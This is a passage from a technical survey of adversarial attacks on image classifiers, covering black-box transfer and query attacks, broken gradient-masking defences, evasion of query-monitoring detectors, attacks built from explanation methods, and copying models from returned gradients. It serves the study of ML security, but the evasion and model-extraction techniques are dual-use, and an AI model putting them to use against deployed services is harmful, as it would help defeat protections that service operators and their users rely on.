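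Papernot and colleagues used the adaptive approach for the first well-known attacks on commercial services, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). They generated synthetic pictures, had the target label them, trained a surrogate on the labelled pictures and attacked the surrogate. According to Ilyas and colleagues, this method fooled classifiers hosted by Google, Amazon and MetaMind and got past several defences. But these were easier targets than Google Cloud Vision. The Google service that Papernot's group attacked trained a model on each customer's data, and the group had given it small datasets such as MNIST. They also counted any wrong label as a success. Brendel and colleagues doubted that synthetic pictures would work as well for varied photographs as for handwritten digits.

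Transfer is much less reliable when the attacker wants a particular label. In another early test, Yanpei Liu and colleagues made targeted examples on several ImageNet networks together and submitted them to Clarifai without querying it first, and only 18% transferred. Attacks can transfer far more often, as did the untargeted attacks of Kurakin and colleagues and the 2025 driving-model patches of Fernandez and colleagues.

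### Sorting attacks by what they assume

The five levels leave something out. An attacker with no queries but a million similar photographs may do better than one with 500 queries and no photographs. Suya and colleagues therefore sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, published between 2014 and 2023, along four dimensions:

- **Query access:** whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt.
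- **Feedback:** whether each query returns only the label, the top k scores or all the scores.
- **Quality of auxiliary data:** whether the attacker's own data overlaps fully, partly or not at all with the data the target learned from.
- **Quantity of auxiliary data:** whether there is enough of it to train a useful model.

Feedback matters only if the attacker can make queries, so the scheme has 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues found no attacks for half of them. For example, they found none designed for an attacker who has plenty of data that overlaps only partly with the target's, although anyone who can download pictures from the internet is in that position. Ready-made models complicate the scheme, because an attacker who downloads a classifier benefits from its training data without having that data. Suya and colleagues treat this as a separate sub-category.

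The column for top-k scores contains only the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, even though many real services return these scores. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to use them. In targeted attacks with only the top score visible and up to 100,000 queries, their version clearly beat the older attack as the number of queries grew. But SignFlip, which uses only labels, mostly beat both. An attacker with more information shouldn't do worse, since the attacker can ignore the scores. SignFlip's advantage reflects how little work has gone into using top-k scores. With 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with access to every score succeeded almost always, so a good top-k attack should have a lot of room to improve on the label-only result.

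The second experiment by Suya and colleagues addresses an unfair comparison. A published attack, ODS-RGF, had outperformed the Square Attack, but it had used four surrogate models while the Square Attack had used none. They gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way: they attacked the surrogates first, sent the resulting pictures to the target, and ran the Square Attack only on those that failed to transfer.

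| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack without surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

An average of 117 queries probably combines two very different groups. If the pictures that failed to transfer needed the usual 2,317 queries each, about 95% of all the pictures must have succeeded at the first attempt.

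Suya and colleagues also question the usual practice of comparing transfer attacks after a fixed number of gradient steps, because an attacker cares about time. SMI-FGSM and MIDI-FGSM are both refined versions of the basic iterative method. SMI-FGSM looked slightly better after 100 steps, but MIDI-FGSM runs almost twice as fast and did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of five images. MIDI-FGSM's success rate on the target, a DenseNet, was below 20% at the conventional 40 steps and approached 80% with enough time.

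This seems to contradict Kurakin and colleagues' finding that iterative attacks transfer worse than FGSM, but they used plain iterative attacks and a single surrogate. The newer attacks target four surrogates at once and smooth or vary the gradients to avoid overfitting to one network.

The attacker still doesn't know when to stop. The examples fooled all the surrogates almost immediately, long before the success rate on the target stopped rising. The loss on the surrogates isn't a reliable guide either. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, the success rate peaked after about ten steps, but the loss on the surrogates kept rising until the end.

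The ranking of attacks that use queries can also depend on whether queries or computing time are limited. A label-only attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each query using a statistical model of the earlier responses, did best with up to 1,000 queries. RayS, a simpler search, had a much higher success rate for the same computing time. An attacker who pays per query would therefore favour the Bayesian attack, while one who has an encrypted copy of the model at home would favour RayS.

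### Why hiding the gradients failed

Gradients greatly reduce the computation an attack needs, so a defender might try to make the gradients useless even to someone who has the weights. Many early defences did this, often by accident, and appeared very successful.

In defensive distillation, the engineer trains a network with a softmax that divides all the scores by a temperature $T$. The engineer then trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities at the same temperature, and uses this second network with $T = 1$. According to Brendel and colleagues, the defense reduced the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%.

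Suppose a network has two classes and its scores are divided by $T = 100$ during training. If the divided scores differ by 5, the network is 99.3% confident. In use, the scores are not divided, so they differ by 500, and the probability of the other class is about $10^{-217}$. The gradient of the loss is proportional to this probability and rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it leaves the input unchanged.

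But the boundary between the classes hasn't moved, because dividing or multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change which is highest. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the scores before the softmax, the success rate went back to almost 100%. The Boundary Attack, which never uses a gradient, also succeeded. On MNIST, its perturbations were barely larger for the distilled network than for an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, their median squared size roughly doubled but remained tiny.

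Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 how common this was. They examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. Their methods depend on how the gradient goes missing:

- Some defences include a step without a useful slope, such as rounding each pixel to a few brightness levels. The attacker keeps the rounding when running the model forwards and pretends during backpropagation that it isn't there. Since rounding changes a picture only slightly, the resulting gradient is usually good enough.
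- Others transform the input at random, so that each gradient is different. The attacker averages the gradients over many random draws.
- In others, a very long computation makes the gradient shrink to nothing or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in different variables to shorten the computation.

These failures complicate the ordering of access levels. In cryptography, a system that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less. Mahmood and colleagues point out that this often doesn't hold in tests of machine-learning defences, where a white-box attack may fail and a black-box one succeed. Strictly speaking, this is a weakness of the test, because an attacker who has the weights can also run black-box attacks such as the Square Attack or HopSkipJump. A defence is secure against white-box attackers only if it withstands those too. "White-box" can describe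 either the attacker's access or the information an algorithm uses, so a defence that stops a white-box algorithm may not stop an attacker with white-box access.

Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences from 2018 or later, using surrogate models trained on the defence's outputs and the pure black-box attack. Seven improved security by less than 25% compared with no defence.

Masking can also affect attacks that estimate gradients from scores. If the scores are flat around a picture, finite differences are zero, and a little randomness in each answer hides the small differences that NES needs. Mahmood and colleagues cite evidence that adding faint random noise to every input can be enough to deter query attacks. The same noise does not stop adversarial examples made in advance on a surrogate model.

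### Watching for similar queries

A service can also look for attacks in its traffic. At each step, NES sends 50 nearly identical pictures, whose pixel values typically differ from the current image's by a quarter of a brightness level. The Boundary Attack may send a million variations of one photograph. Ordinary customers seldom send so many similar pictures. Chen and colleagues note that a service could treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud and filter them out, and they give this as a reason to design attacks that use fewer queries.

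*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) develops this idea. The service stores a compact description of each recent query and compares every new query with the stored ones. If a new picture is too similar to many earlier ones, the service flags the account. This requires no change to the classifier, and it can detect an attack even if no single picture looks suspicious.

The threshold is difficult to set. Customers who upload video frames or several shots of the same scene also send near-copies, so a strict threshold blocks legitimate users. A loose one lets the attacker evade detection by making larger changes between queries. If the service compares queries only within an account, the attacker can spread them over many accounts. Comparing queries across all accounts prevents this, but the service must then store and search everyone's queries.

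Surrogates are a more basic problem for this defence. An attacker who uses the service to label a collection of different photographs sends each one only once, so the service sees few near-copies. The attacker then computes the attack on their own machine, so a pure transfer attack leaves the service no series of similar queries to compare. In the experiment that tried transfer first and then the Square Attack, monitoring could have caught only the pictures that needed a long search.

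## Attacks built from explanation methods

The fast gradient attack starts from the simplest explanation of a prediction, the gradient. Liu and colleagues claim that an attacker who starts from a different explanation gets a different type of attack. They discuss four other methods:

| Explanation method | What it computes | Related attack | Label that changes from FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | The average of many gradients near the input | One step against the average | None clearly, though "one-shot" becomes doubtful |
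| Integrated gradients | The sum of gradients along a path to the input | Iterative attack | One-shot becomes iterative |
| LIME | A simple model fitted to the target's outputs near the input | Attack on the simple model | White-box becomes black-box |
| Activation maximisation | An input that strongly excites a class or a neuron | The same pattern added to every input | Data-dependent becomes universal |

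Some of these pairings rest only on a similarity between formulas. For others, researchers have built the attack and measured how well it works.

### SmoothGrad

Maps of the plain gradient look noisy. SmoothGrad makes $N$ copies of the picture, adds different random noise $z_k$ to each, and averages the gradients:

$$w_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_x f_c(x_0 + z_k).$$

Liu and colleagues suggest using this average to attack a model, just as FGSM uses the plain gradient. This helps when the loss has small ripples. Suppose a model has one input and the loss changes by $J(d) = d - 0.02\sin(100d)$ when the input changes by $d$. The slope at the clean input is $-1$, so FGSM with a budget of 0.3 moves to $d = -0.3$ and lowers the loss by 0.32. The average slope over a whole ripple is $+1$, so a step based on the average moves to $d = 0.3$ and raises the loss by 0.32.

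Averaging doesn't help with the earlier toy loss, $d - 5d^2$. Its slope falls at a constant rate, so the average slope over a symmetric neighbourhood equals the slope at the centre, and the attacker still overshoots. SmoothGrad corrects for roughness near the picture, while an iterative attack also measures how the loss changes further away.

The attack is still data-dependent and, in this form, white-box. Whether it's one-shot depends on whether one counts explanations or gradients. Liu and colleagues call FGSM one-shot because the attacker interprets the model once. With 50 noisy copies, the attacker also produces one explanation and takes one step, but computes as many gradients as in 50 steps of PGD. The randomised single-step attack of Tramèr and colleagues is close to the case $N = 1$.

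Some attacks are built from explanation methods. *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* (Huang and Kong, 2022) lists a 2020 attack called "Smoothed Gradient" among several that combine gradients from many points to keep the perturbation from overfitting to the surrogate model.

### Integrated gradients

A plain gradient can be zero even when a feature matters, which researchers call saturation. Suppose a class score rises with a pixel's value up to 1 and then stays flat, so $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, and the pixel's value is 2. The gradient is zero, although the score would fall from 1 to 0 if the pixel were set to 0.

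Integrated gradients avoids the problem by collecting slopes on the way up. It starts from a baseline picture $x^b$, usually a black one, and moves in a straight line to $x_0$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_{0,i} - x^b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x^b + \eta(x_0 - x^b)\big)\,d\eta.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the result is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. This equals the difference between the scores of the picture and the baseline. The values for all pixels always add up to this difference, $f_c(x_0) - f_c(x^b)$. In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over a few dozen points.

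Liu and colleagues compare this with the basic iterative method because both use a series of gradients along a path, but the likeness is loose. The path for integrated gradients ends at the clean image, and its points are known in advance, so a computer can process them all together. An iterative attack starts at the clean image, and each new point depends on the gradient at the previous one. It also doesn't require integrated gradients.

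Huang and Kong built an attack that does use the explanation. They put it in place of the gradient in the sign step:

$$x^* = x_0 - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\mathrm{IG}(f_c, x_0)\big).$$

The attacker can take this step once or repeat it, computing a new explanation each time. This version of the attack is called TAIG-S, for its straight path. A second version, TAIG-R, adds random noise to 30 points along the path and sums the integrated gradients of the short segments between them.

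They argue that for ReLU networks the signs of integrated gradients approximate those of the plain gradient. Their proof sets all second derivatives to zero, which leaves out the kinks where the slope jumps. The saturated pixel has such a kink on its path, so its gradient is 0 but its integrated gradient is 1. Their measurements on a ResNet-50 are more informative, with the signs agreeing for 68% of entries with the straight path and 58% with the random one. Chance agreement would be about 50%.

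The main test used adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50 from 5,000 ImageNet photographs and tried on five other networks. The next table gives average success rates on those five networks, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. SI uses scaled copies of the picture, LinBP skips some non-linear units during backpropagation, and AOA is designed to change the network's attention map.

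| Attack | One step | Many steps | Many steps with 1,500 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOA | 31.1% | 35.2% | not given |
| SI | 37.9% | 44.8% | 46.7% |
| LinBP | 33.3% | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| TAIG-S | 41.4% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| TAIG-R | 55.8% | 79.8% | 79.8% |

The last column matters because TAIG computes 30 gradients per step, for 50 steps. Giving SI and LinBP the same number of gradients hardly helped them, so TAIG-R's lead doesn't come from extra computation. But LinBP did better on SENet, one of the five networks, at all three budgets in the main comparison. In targeted attacks with a budget of 0.1, TAIG-R succeeded 26.0% of the time and LinBP 10.1%. Against six defences, with a budget of 16/255, TAIG-R averaged 70.8% and LinBP 45.2%.

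It's less clear that the attack's success comes from the explanation itself. With a black baseline, the points on the straight path are darker copies of the picture, and only the sign of the summed gradients matters. TAIG-S therefore closely resembles SI, and beats it by about five points when both use 1,500 gradients. Most of the gain comes with the random path, which adds noise as SmoothGrad does. Huang and Kong suggest that an attack is stronger on the network it was computed on when its signs agree more closely with the plain gradient's. Yet in the one-step test, the random path agreed less with the plain gradient but fooled the ResNet-50 it was computed on 96.5% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the straight path.

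### Attributing a prediction to neurons

An attacker can attribute a prediction to the neurons of a middle layer instead of to pixels. Different networks tend to share features at that level, so an attack that disrupts the important ones should transfer well. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the NAA attack on this idea in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*.

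Exact attribution would take close to a million gradient computations at each point on the path, one for every neuron. Zhang and colleagues assume that, along the path, the gradients in the network's earlier layers are uncorrelated with those in its later layers. The attribution of neuron $j$ then simplifies to

$$A_j \approx (y_j - y'_j)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial y_j}(x_m),$$

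where $y_j$ is the neuron's activation for the picture, $y'_j$ is its activation for a black image, and the $x_m$ are $n$ points on the straight path between the two. Each point now takes one gradient computation. The attacker perturbs the picture to make the sum of all the $A_j$ as small as possible, which weakens neurons that support the correct class and strengthens those that oppose it.

The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, and ten steps. The results are for examples made on an Inception v3, and the averages are calculated from the rates reported for each network. MIM is an iterative attack with momentum, and the other three baselines disturb a middle layer using simpler measures of importance.

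| Attack | The Inception v3 itself | Three other ordinary networks | Five adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 100.0% | 37.9% | 16.6% |
| NRDM | 90.9% | 55.3% | 14.1% |
| FDA | 81.3% | 38.1% | 9.8% |
| FIA | 98.3% | 78.0% | 39.4% |
| NAA | 98.1% | 81.5% | 51.4% |

NAA's lead over FIA is small on ordinary networks and much larger on the adversarially trained ones. FIA also weights neurons by importance, using gradients averaged over copies of the picture with parts randomly removed. Most of the improvement over MIM on ordinary networks therefore comes from weighting neurons by importance, rather than from using integrated gradients to do so. The advantage also shrinks against some defences. When Zhang and colleagues combined each attack with random changes to the input, all five success rates on a PGD-trained network were between 41.5% and 46.8%.

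The choice of layer matters too. Attacks on deep layers worked best on the Inception v3 itself, while attacks on middle layers transferred best.

NAA also separates the number of explanations from the number of steps, but in the opposite direction from SmoothGrad. It averages the later layers' gradients once, over 30 points, and then takes ten steps using those fixed weights. The attack is iterative, even though one could say that the attacker interprets the model once. One-step TAIG also uses 30 gradients for its explanation but takes a single step. The phrase "we only perform interpretation once" fits both attacks, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

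Later work changes the path. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *DANAA*, attribute the output to middle-layer neurons along a curved, adversarial path instead of a straight one. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path*, argue that earlier attacks transferred poorly because they used integrated gradients, a method designed for explanation, without adapting it for attacks. The largest improvement they report over the latest attack of this kind is 37.3%.

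### LIME

LIME explains a prediction without using gradients. It sends varied copies of the input to the model, records the outputs, and fits a simple model $g$ to them:

$$\min_g \sum_{x'} e^{-d(x_0, x')}\big(f(x') - g(x')\big)^2 + \alpha\, C(g).$$

The sum runs over the varied copies $x'$, and close copies count more than distant ones. The term $C(g)$ keeps $g$ simple. If $g$ is linear, its coefficients are the explanation.

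An attacker can then use $g$ as a surrogate, which only has to imitate the target near one picture. Liu and colleagues note that this approach also works on decision trees, which have no useful gradients, and might get past defences that obfuscate gradients. The drawback is that the attacker has to fit a new $g$ for every input. Liu and colleagues give no success rates.

Related attacks do have success rates. Suppose the attacker adds Gaussian noise $z$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the picture, counts all the copies equally, drops the simplicity term, and fits a linear $g$. With enough copies, the coefficients of $g$ approach

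$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_0 + z)\, z\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x_0 + z)\big].$$

The left side is the usual least-squares formula, and integration by parts turns it into the right side, which SmoothGrad averages. The NES attack estimates the left side from scores, so the results of Ilyas and colleagues also show that a very similar attack works, although they didn't derive it from an explanation.

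SmoothGrad and this simple form of LIME thus estimate the same list of numbers, SmoothGrad from gradients and LIME from outputs. Whether the attack is white-box or black-box depends on how the attacker obtains the explanation.

Working from outputs takes more queries. A linear $g$ for a 224×224 colour picture has 150,529 coefficients including the constant, so fitting it exactly takes at least that many queries. Using one coefficient per colour channel for each 8×8 block reduces the number to 2,353, but the attacker can then only change each channel of a block as a whole.

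### Activation maximisation

The methods so far explain a prediction for a particular picture. Activation maximisation asks what a part of the network responds to in general. It searches for the input

$$x' = \arg\max_x \; h(x) - \alpha\, C(x),$$

where $h$ is the activation of a neuron or the score of a class, and $C$ penalises extreme inputs. Since no clean picture appears in the formula, Liu and colleagues propose adding a scaled copy of $x'$ to any picture as a targeted universal attack.

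This works perfectly for the logistic classifier with 100 inputs. If $h$ is the score and $C$ is the squared length, the solution is $x' = w/(2\alpha)$, and adding it raises every input's score by the same amount. In a deep network, a pattern that produces a high class score on its own may have much less effect when added to a photograph, because the photograph changes how the neurons respond.

The data-free perturbations of Mopuri and Garg and the patches of Brown and colleagues come close to this idea. But the search for the patches used real photographs, and picture-like noise improved the later data-free perturbations, so what surrounds the pattern during the search matters. Liu and colleagues also describe the reverse search, which minimises a detector's confidence that a person is present. People can attach the resulting patches to their clothes to avoid detection.

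The attack does change a label here, but only one. The attacker still needs gradients to find the pattern and usually takes hundreds of steps.

### Explanations that change while the label stays

Explanations can also be the target of an attack. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for small perturbations that change the explanation but keep the predicted label. They perturbed 512 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, using 300 steps per picture and a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the explanation now marked a cloud above it as important.

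On average, explanations made before and after adding random noise shared less than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels. Deliberate attacks of the same size changed the explanations far more. Integrated gradients was harder to manipulate than the other two methods tested, plain gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes importance backwards through the layers.

The reason is curvature. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient of a score $S$ by approximately

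$$\nabla S(x_0 + \delta) - \nabla S(x_0) \approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has $H = 0$, so nobody can change its gradient explanation by changing the input. In a strongly curved network a small $\delta$ can change the gradient a lot.

Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient map is correct for both pictures, because each map describes the network's sensitivity at its own input. Fragile explanations therefore don't prevent attacks built from them. The attacker only has to compute a new explanation after changing the input. Fragility is a bigger problem for defenders, some of whom train detectors to spot adversarial examples by their unusual explanations. Liu and colleagues warn that an attacker can control the prediction and the explanation together.

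### Readable maps and useful directions

People design explanations for human readers, so an explanation can leave out information that an attacker needs. In the classifier with 100 inputs, all the weights have the same magnitude, so a saliency map that shows only magnitudes would be uniformly grey. It would be useless to an attacker, who needs the signs of the weights.

An adversarial perturbation is usually a poor explanation. FGSM shifts a barely relevant pixel as far as the most important one, and the attacker wants the change to go unnoticed. The aims of explaining and attacking conflict less in adversarially trained networks. Liu and colleagues cite work showing that these networks have cleaner gradient maps and that their adversarial examples tend to resemble, to people, the class the network predicts.

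### When a service returns explanations

Some customers want to know why a model rejected their loan application or flagged their scan. Suppose a company explains each prediction by returning the signed gradient, but keeps the model's weights private. An outsider can then run FGSM with one request, or 20 steps of PGD with 20 requests. With finite differences, those 20 steps would take millions of requests.

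The outsider may also be able to copy the model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that one request is enough for a logistic classifier, whose gradient is $f(1-f)\,w$. In the toy example, $f$ is about 0.62, so the returned gradient has entries of about $\pm 0.0235$. Dividing them by $f(1-f)$, which is about 0.235, gives the weights of $\pm 0.1$, and the score then gives the constant $b$.

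They also prove a result for networks with one hidden layer of $h$ ReLUs:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i^T x, 0).$$

The gradient is constant until a ReLU switches on or off, when it jumps by $w_i A_i$ or $-w_i A_i$. For example, if the gradient changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$, the unit that switched on contributes $(0, 2)$. The attacker finds these jumps by binary search along a random line, then uses the outputs at further points to work out the missing signs. If the rows $A_i$ are linearly independent, this takes on the order of $h \log h$ queries, however many inputs the network has. An attacker who sees only outputs needs a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to $h$ times the number of inputs.

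For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients. On MNIST, the copy of a convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. On CIFAR-10, reconstructing the same type of network took 100 queries instead of 10,000. Gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold for VGG11 and ResNet-18, and they helped very little when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy VGG11. Returning SmoothGrad maps instead of plain gradients made practically no difference.

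The explanation service in these experiments was hypothetical, and the researchers measured the copy's accuracy but did not test whether adversarial examples made on it would transfer. *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026), a review, describes a later use of the idea, a method called MEGEX that copies a model without any of its training data. Earlier methods of this kind had to estimate the target's gradients from repeated queries, but MEGEX takes them from the explanations. Its designers prove that, in their setting, its updates equal those of an attacker with white-box access.

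An outsider who has only input gradients has partial access to the model. They can run FGSM, PGD and TAIG, but not NAA, which needs the network's internal activations. They also can't replace a rounding step during backpropagation, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did. If "white-box" only requires having gradients, it includes people who have never seen the model's weights.

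## The eight combinations of the three labels

Each of the three labels has an opposite, which gives eight possible combinations. FGSM, PGD and other well-known attacks cover five of them. *You Only Query Once* (Willmott, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) describes a sixth, a black-box universal attack that sends each picture to the target only once. The remaining two, both one-shot and universal, have no clear published example. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) comes close to the white-box one, and *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) comes close to the black-box one.

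| Gradient computations | Perturbation | Access to the target | Published attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Data-dependent | White-box | FGSM |
| One-shot | Data-dependent | Black-box | FGSM on a surrogate, as in the transfer tests of Kurakin and colleagues |
| One-shot | Universal | White-box | No clear example; the singular-vector method comes closest |
| One-shot | Universal | Black-box | No clear example; procedural noise comes closest, but uses no gradient |
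| Iterative | Data-dependent | White-box | PGD |
| Iterative | Data-dependent | Black-box | The NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues |
| Iterative | Universal | White-box | The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
| Iterative | Universal | Black-box | You Only Query Once, by Willmott and colleagues |

Early research concentrated on a few of these combinations. The 2018 survey *Adversarial Examples* catalogues 22 attacks, of which 18 are purely iterative and 18 are purely white-box. Only FGSM is purely single-step. The survey is not fully consistent, since it lists an attack by Huang and colleagues as iterative but describes one version of it as identical to FGSM under an L-infinity limit.

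### Single-step attacks on a surrogate

A one-shot black-box attack sounds like a contradiction, because FGSM needs a gradient and a black-box attacker doesn't have one. The attacker gets round this by computing the gradient on a surrogate, $f_s$:

$$x^* = x_0 + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f_s, x_0, c)\big).$$

The target $f$ doesn't appear in the formula.

*The Attack Generator*, a taxonomy by Assion, Schlicht and colleagues written with self-driving cars in mind, therefore separates the attacker's knowledge of the victim model from the choice of model to compute on. Even an attacker who has the victim's weights may prefer a surrogate if the necessary calculations don't work on the victim, for example because a defence has obfuscated its gradients.

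Researchers disagree about how useful surrogate models are. Hogan and Kailkhura (2018), in *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations*, cite evidence that attacks through a surrogate need larger perturbations and often fail to transfer. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, say the same of universal perturbations. Both groups give this as a reason to query the target directly. But Kurakin and colleagues' untargeted FGSM examples transferred fairly well, so the objection is stronger for targeted attacks.

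### The missing one-shot universal attacks

An attacker with the gradients could average them over $N$ sample pictures and take one full step:

$$v = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(f, x_i, c_i)\Big).$$

This would be the first step of a common iterative search, which *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (2021) describes as an adaptation of PGD that averages gradients over a batch of images and updates one shared perturbation.

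The single step can fail completely. In the logistic classifier with 100 inputs, the loss gradient points along $-w$ for positive examples and along $+w$ for negative ones. If the sample has equally many of both, and the classifier is equally confident about them, the average gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to step in. With many classes, the gradients may not cancel exactly. It's also debatable whether a step that uses $N$ gradients is one-shot.

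The singular-vector method has a similar problem. Adding a small $v$ to a picture $x$ changes the activations of a hidden layer by about $M(x)v$, where $M(x)$ lists the slope of every activation with respect to every pixel. The attacker looks for the pattern that changes the activations most over a few pictures:

$$\max_{\|v\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \sum_i \|M(x_i)\,v\|_q^q.$$

The attacker computes all the slopes at the clean pictures, so the network is linearised only once. But finding the best $v$ requires a power method, which repeatedly multiplies a trial pattern by these slopes. FGSM is the special case with one picture and the loss in place of the hidden layer. The slopes then form a single row, and the best $v$ is given by the signs of its entries.

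Procedural noise comes from computer graphics, where artists use it for textures. Perlin noise, for example, interpolates random values between the points of a grid. The patterns look like universal perturbations, and an attacker can generate them without building, training or querying a network. That makes the attack universal and black-box, but it's hardly one-shot in the sense of FGSM because it uses no gradient. An attacker who can query the network can also search over the noise's few settings. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) proposes regular wave patterns for the same purpose, also without a surrogate. It's plausible that such patterns work, since the random stripes that start the Square Attack often fool a network on their own.

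### Universal attacks that only use queries

Two universal attacks that work entirely by queries are older than those of Willmott and colleagues, who present theirs as the first. The older two also use less information, since they see only the predicted label.

Hogan and Kailkhura search for a good perturbation direction. For each direction, they use bisection to find how far a perturbation must go to change the labels of a chosen share of sample pictures. This turns yes-or-no answers into a distance, which usually changes smoothly with the direction. They then nudge the direction at random and move it whichever way shortens the distance. They tested this on one small CIFAR-10 network with 82.5% accuracy and don't report how many queries it took.

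Wu and colleagues change the perturbation along diagonal stripes, because the early layers of image networks respond strongly to stripes. At each step they try adding and subtracting a stripe, query the network on the sample pictures with both versions, and keep the version that fools it on more pictures. A momentum term stops later steps from undoing earlier ones.

The new element in *You Only Query Once* is a limit on queries per picture, meant to keep a service from noticing a series of near-copies. Willmott and colleagues allow one query per picture, or two in a variant called YOQT. The limit practically forces the attack to be universal, since one or two answers say too little about a picture to build a perturbation just for it. The one-query version, YOQO, works as follows on ImageNet:

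1. Draw 150 random tiles of 3×3 pixels. With three colours, each tile has 27 numbers.
2. Repeat each tile across a picture that the attack hasn't used before, query the target, and calculate the loss from the scores.
3. Rank the tiles by loss. Move the centre of the random distribution towards the best ones, and adjust its spread to favour directions that have worked.
4. Go back to line 1 with new pictures until they run out.

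This is a standard search method called CMA-ES. Forty thousand pictures are enough for about 266 rounds. The small tile makes the search manageable, because a full ImageNet perturbation would have about 150,000 numbers to adjust. Each tile gets a different picture, so a high loss may only mean that the picture was easy to misclassify. CMA-ES ranks the losses and ignores their size, so one freak result can't dominate a round.

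YOQT instead estimates the gradient with finite differences. It adds a test pattern to ten new pictures, subtracts it from the same ten, and averages the differences in loss. After several test patterns, it takes a sign step as in PGD. The next table gives success rates for untargeted attacks on pictures that the attacker hadn't queried and that the network had classified correctly.

| Data and network | Pictures queried | YOQO, one query each | YOQT, two queries each |
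|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 500 | 15.1% | 88.7% |
| | 1,000 | 49.9% | 89.2% |
| | 60,000 | 83.6% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 50,000 | 74.1% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 40,000 | 67.5% | 71.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 40,000 | 67.5% | 76.9% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 40,000 | 72.4% | 64.1% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 40,000 | 22.0% | 45.8% |

On MNIST, YOQT reached 88.7% and YOQO 49.9% when each made 1,000 queries in total, so YOQT's advantage there isn't explained by its making twice as many queries per picture. On ImageNet the budget was 0.05, or 12.75 on the 0-to-255 scale. The white-box perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled 78–94% of pictures with a budget of 10, though on a different set of networks.

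Targeted attacks needed far more queries. For three target classes on ResNet-50, YOQT succeeded on 44–52% of pictures after 4 million queries per class. YOQO reached 20.6% after 40 million queries for the one class tried, an ocarina. Willmott and colleagues concede that these numbers are impractical. YOQO is limited to one query per picture, and the paper describes a pool of about 14 million pictures, so it's unclear how it could make 40 million queries. The abstract reports a 66% success rate for the two-query attack on ImageNet, but the detailed results don't support this. The only similar figure in those results is an average of 66.8% on MNIST.

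"Query once" therefore means once per picture. The whole attack takes tens of thousands of queries or more, and it also needs the scores and, in the untargeted case, the correct labels. Willmott and colleagues didn't test it against a detector. A service that compares whole pictures should not detect the attack, but one that looks for repeated tiles might.

### Why the labels collapse for a linear model

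The eight combinations are different attacks only because networks are nonlinear. Take a linear model with two classes, a score $s = w^Tx + b$, and a correct class $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x J = -y\,\sigma(-ys)\,w.$$

The factor $\sigma(-ys)$ is always positive, so it changes the gradient's length but not its direction. If no pixel reaches the limit of its valid range, a one-shot attack with step size $\epsilon$ and an iterative attack with $k$ steps of size $\epsilon/k$ therefore end at the same point, $x_0 - \epsilon y \operatorname{sign}(w)$.

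For a fixed budget $\epsilon$, the perturbation $-\epsilon y \operatorname{sign}(w)$ depends on the input only through its class, so an attacker needs to prepare only two patterns. The smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary, $-(s/\|w\|_2^2)\,w$, points the same way for every input in a class, but its length depends on the score $s$.

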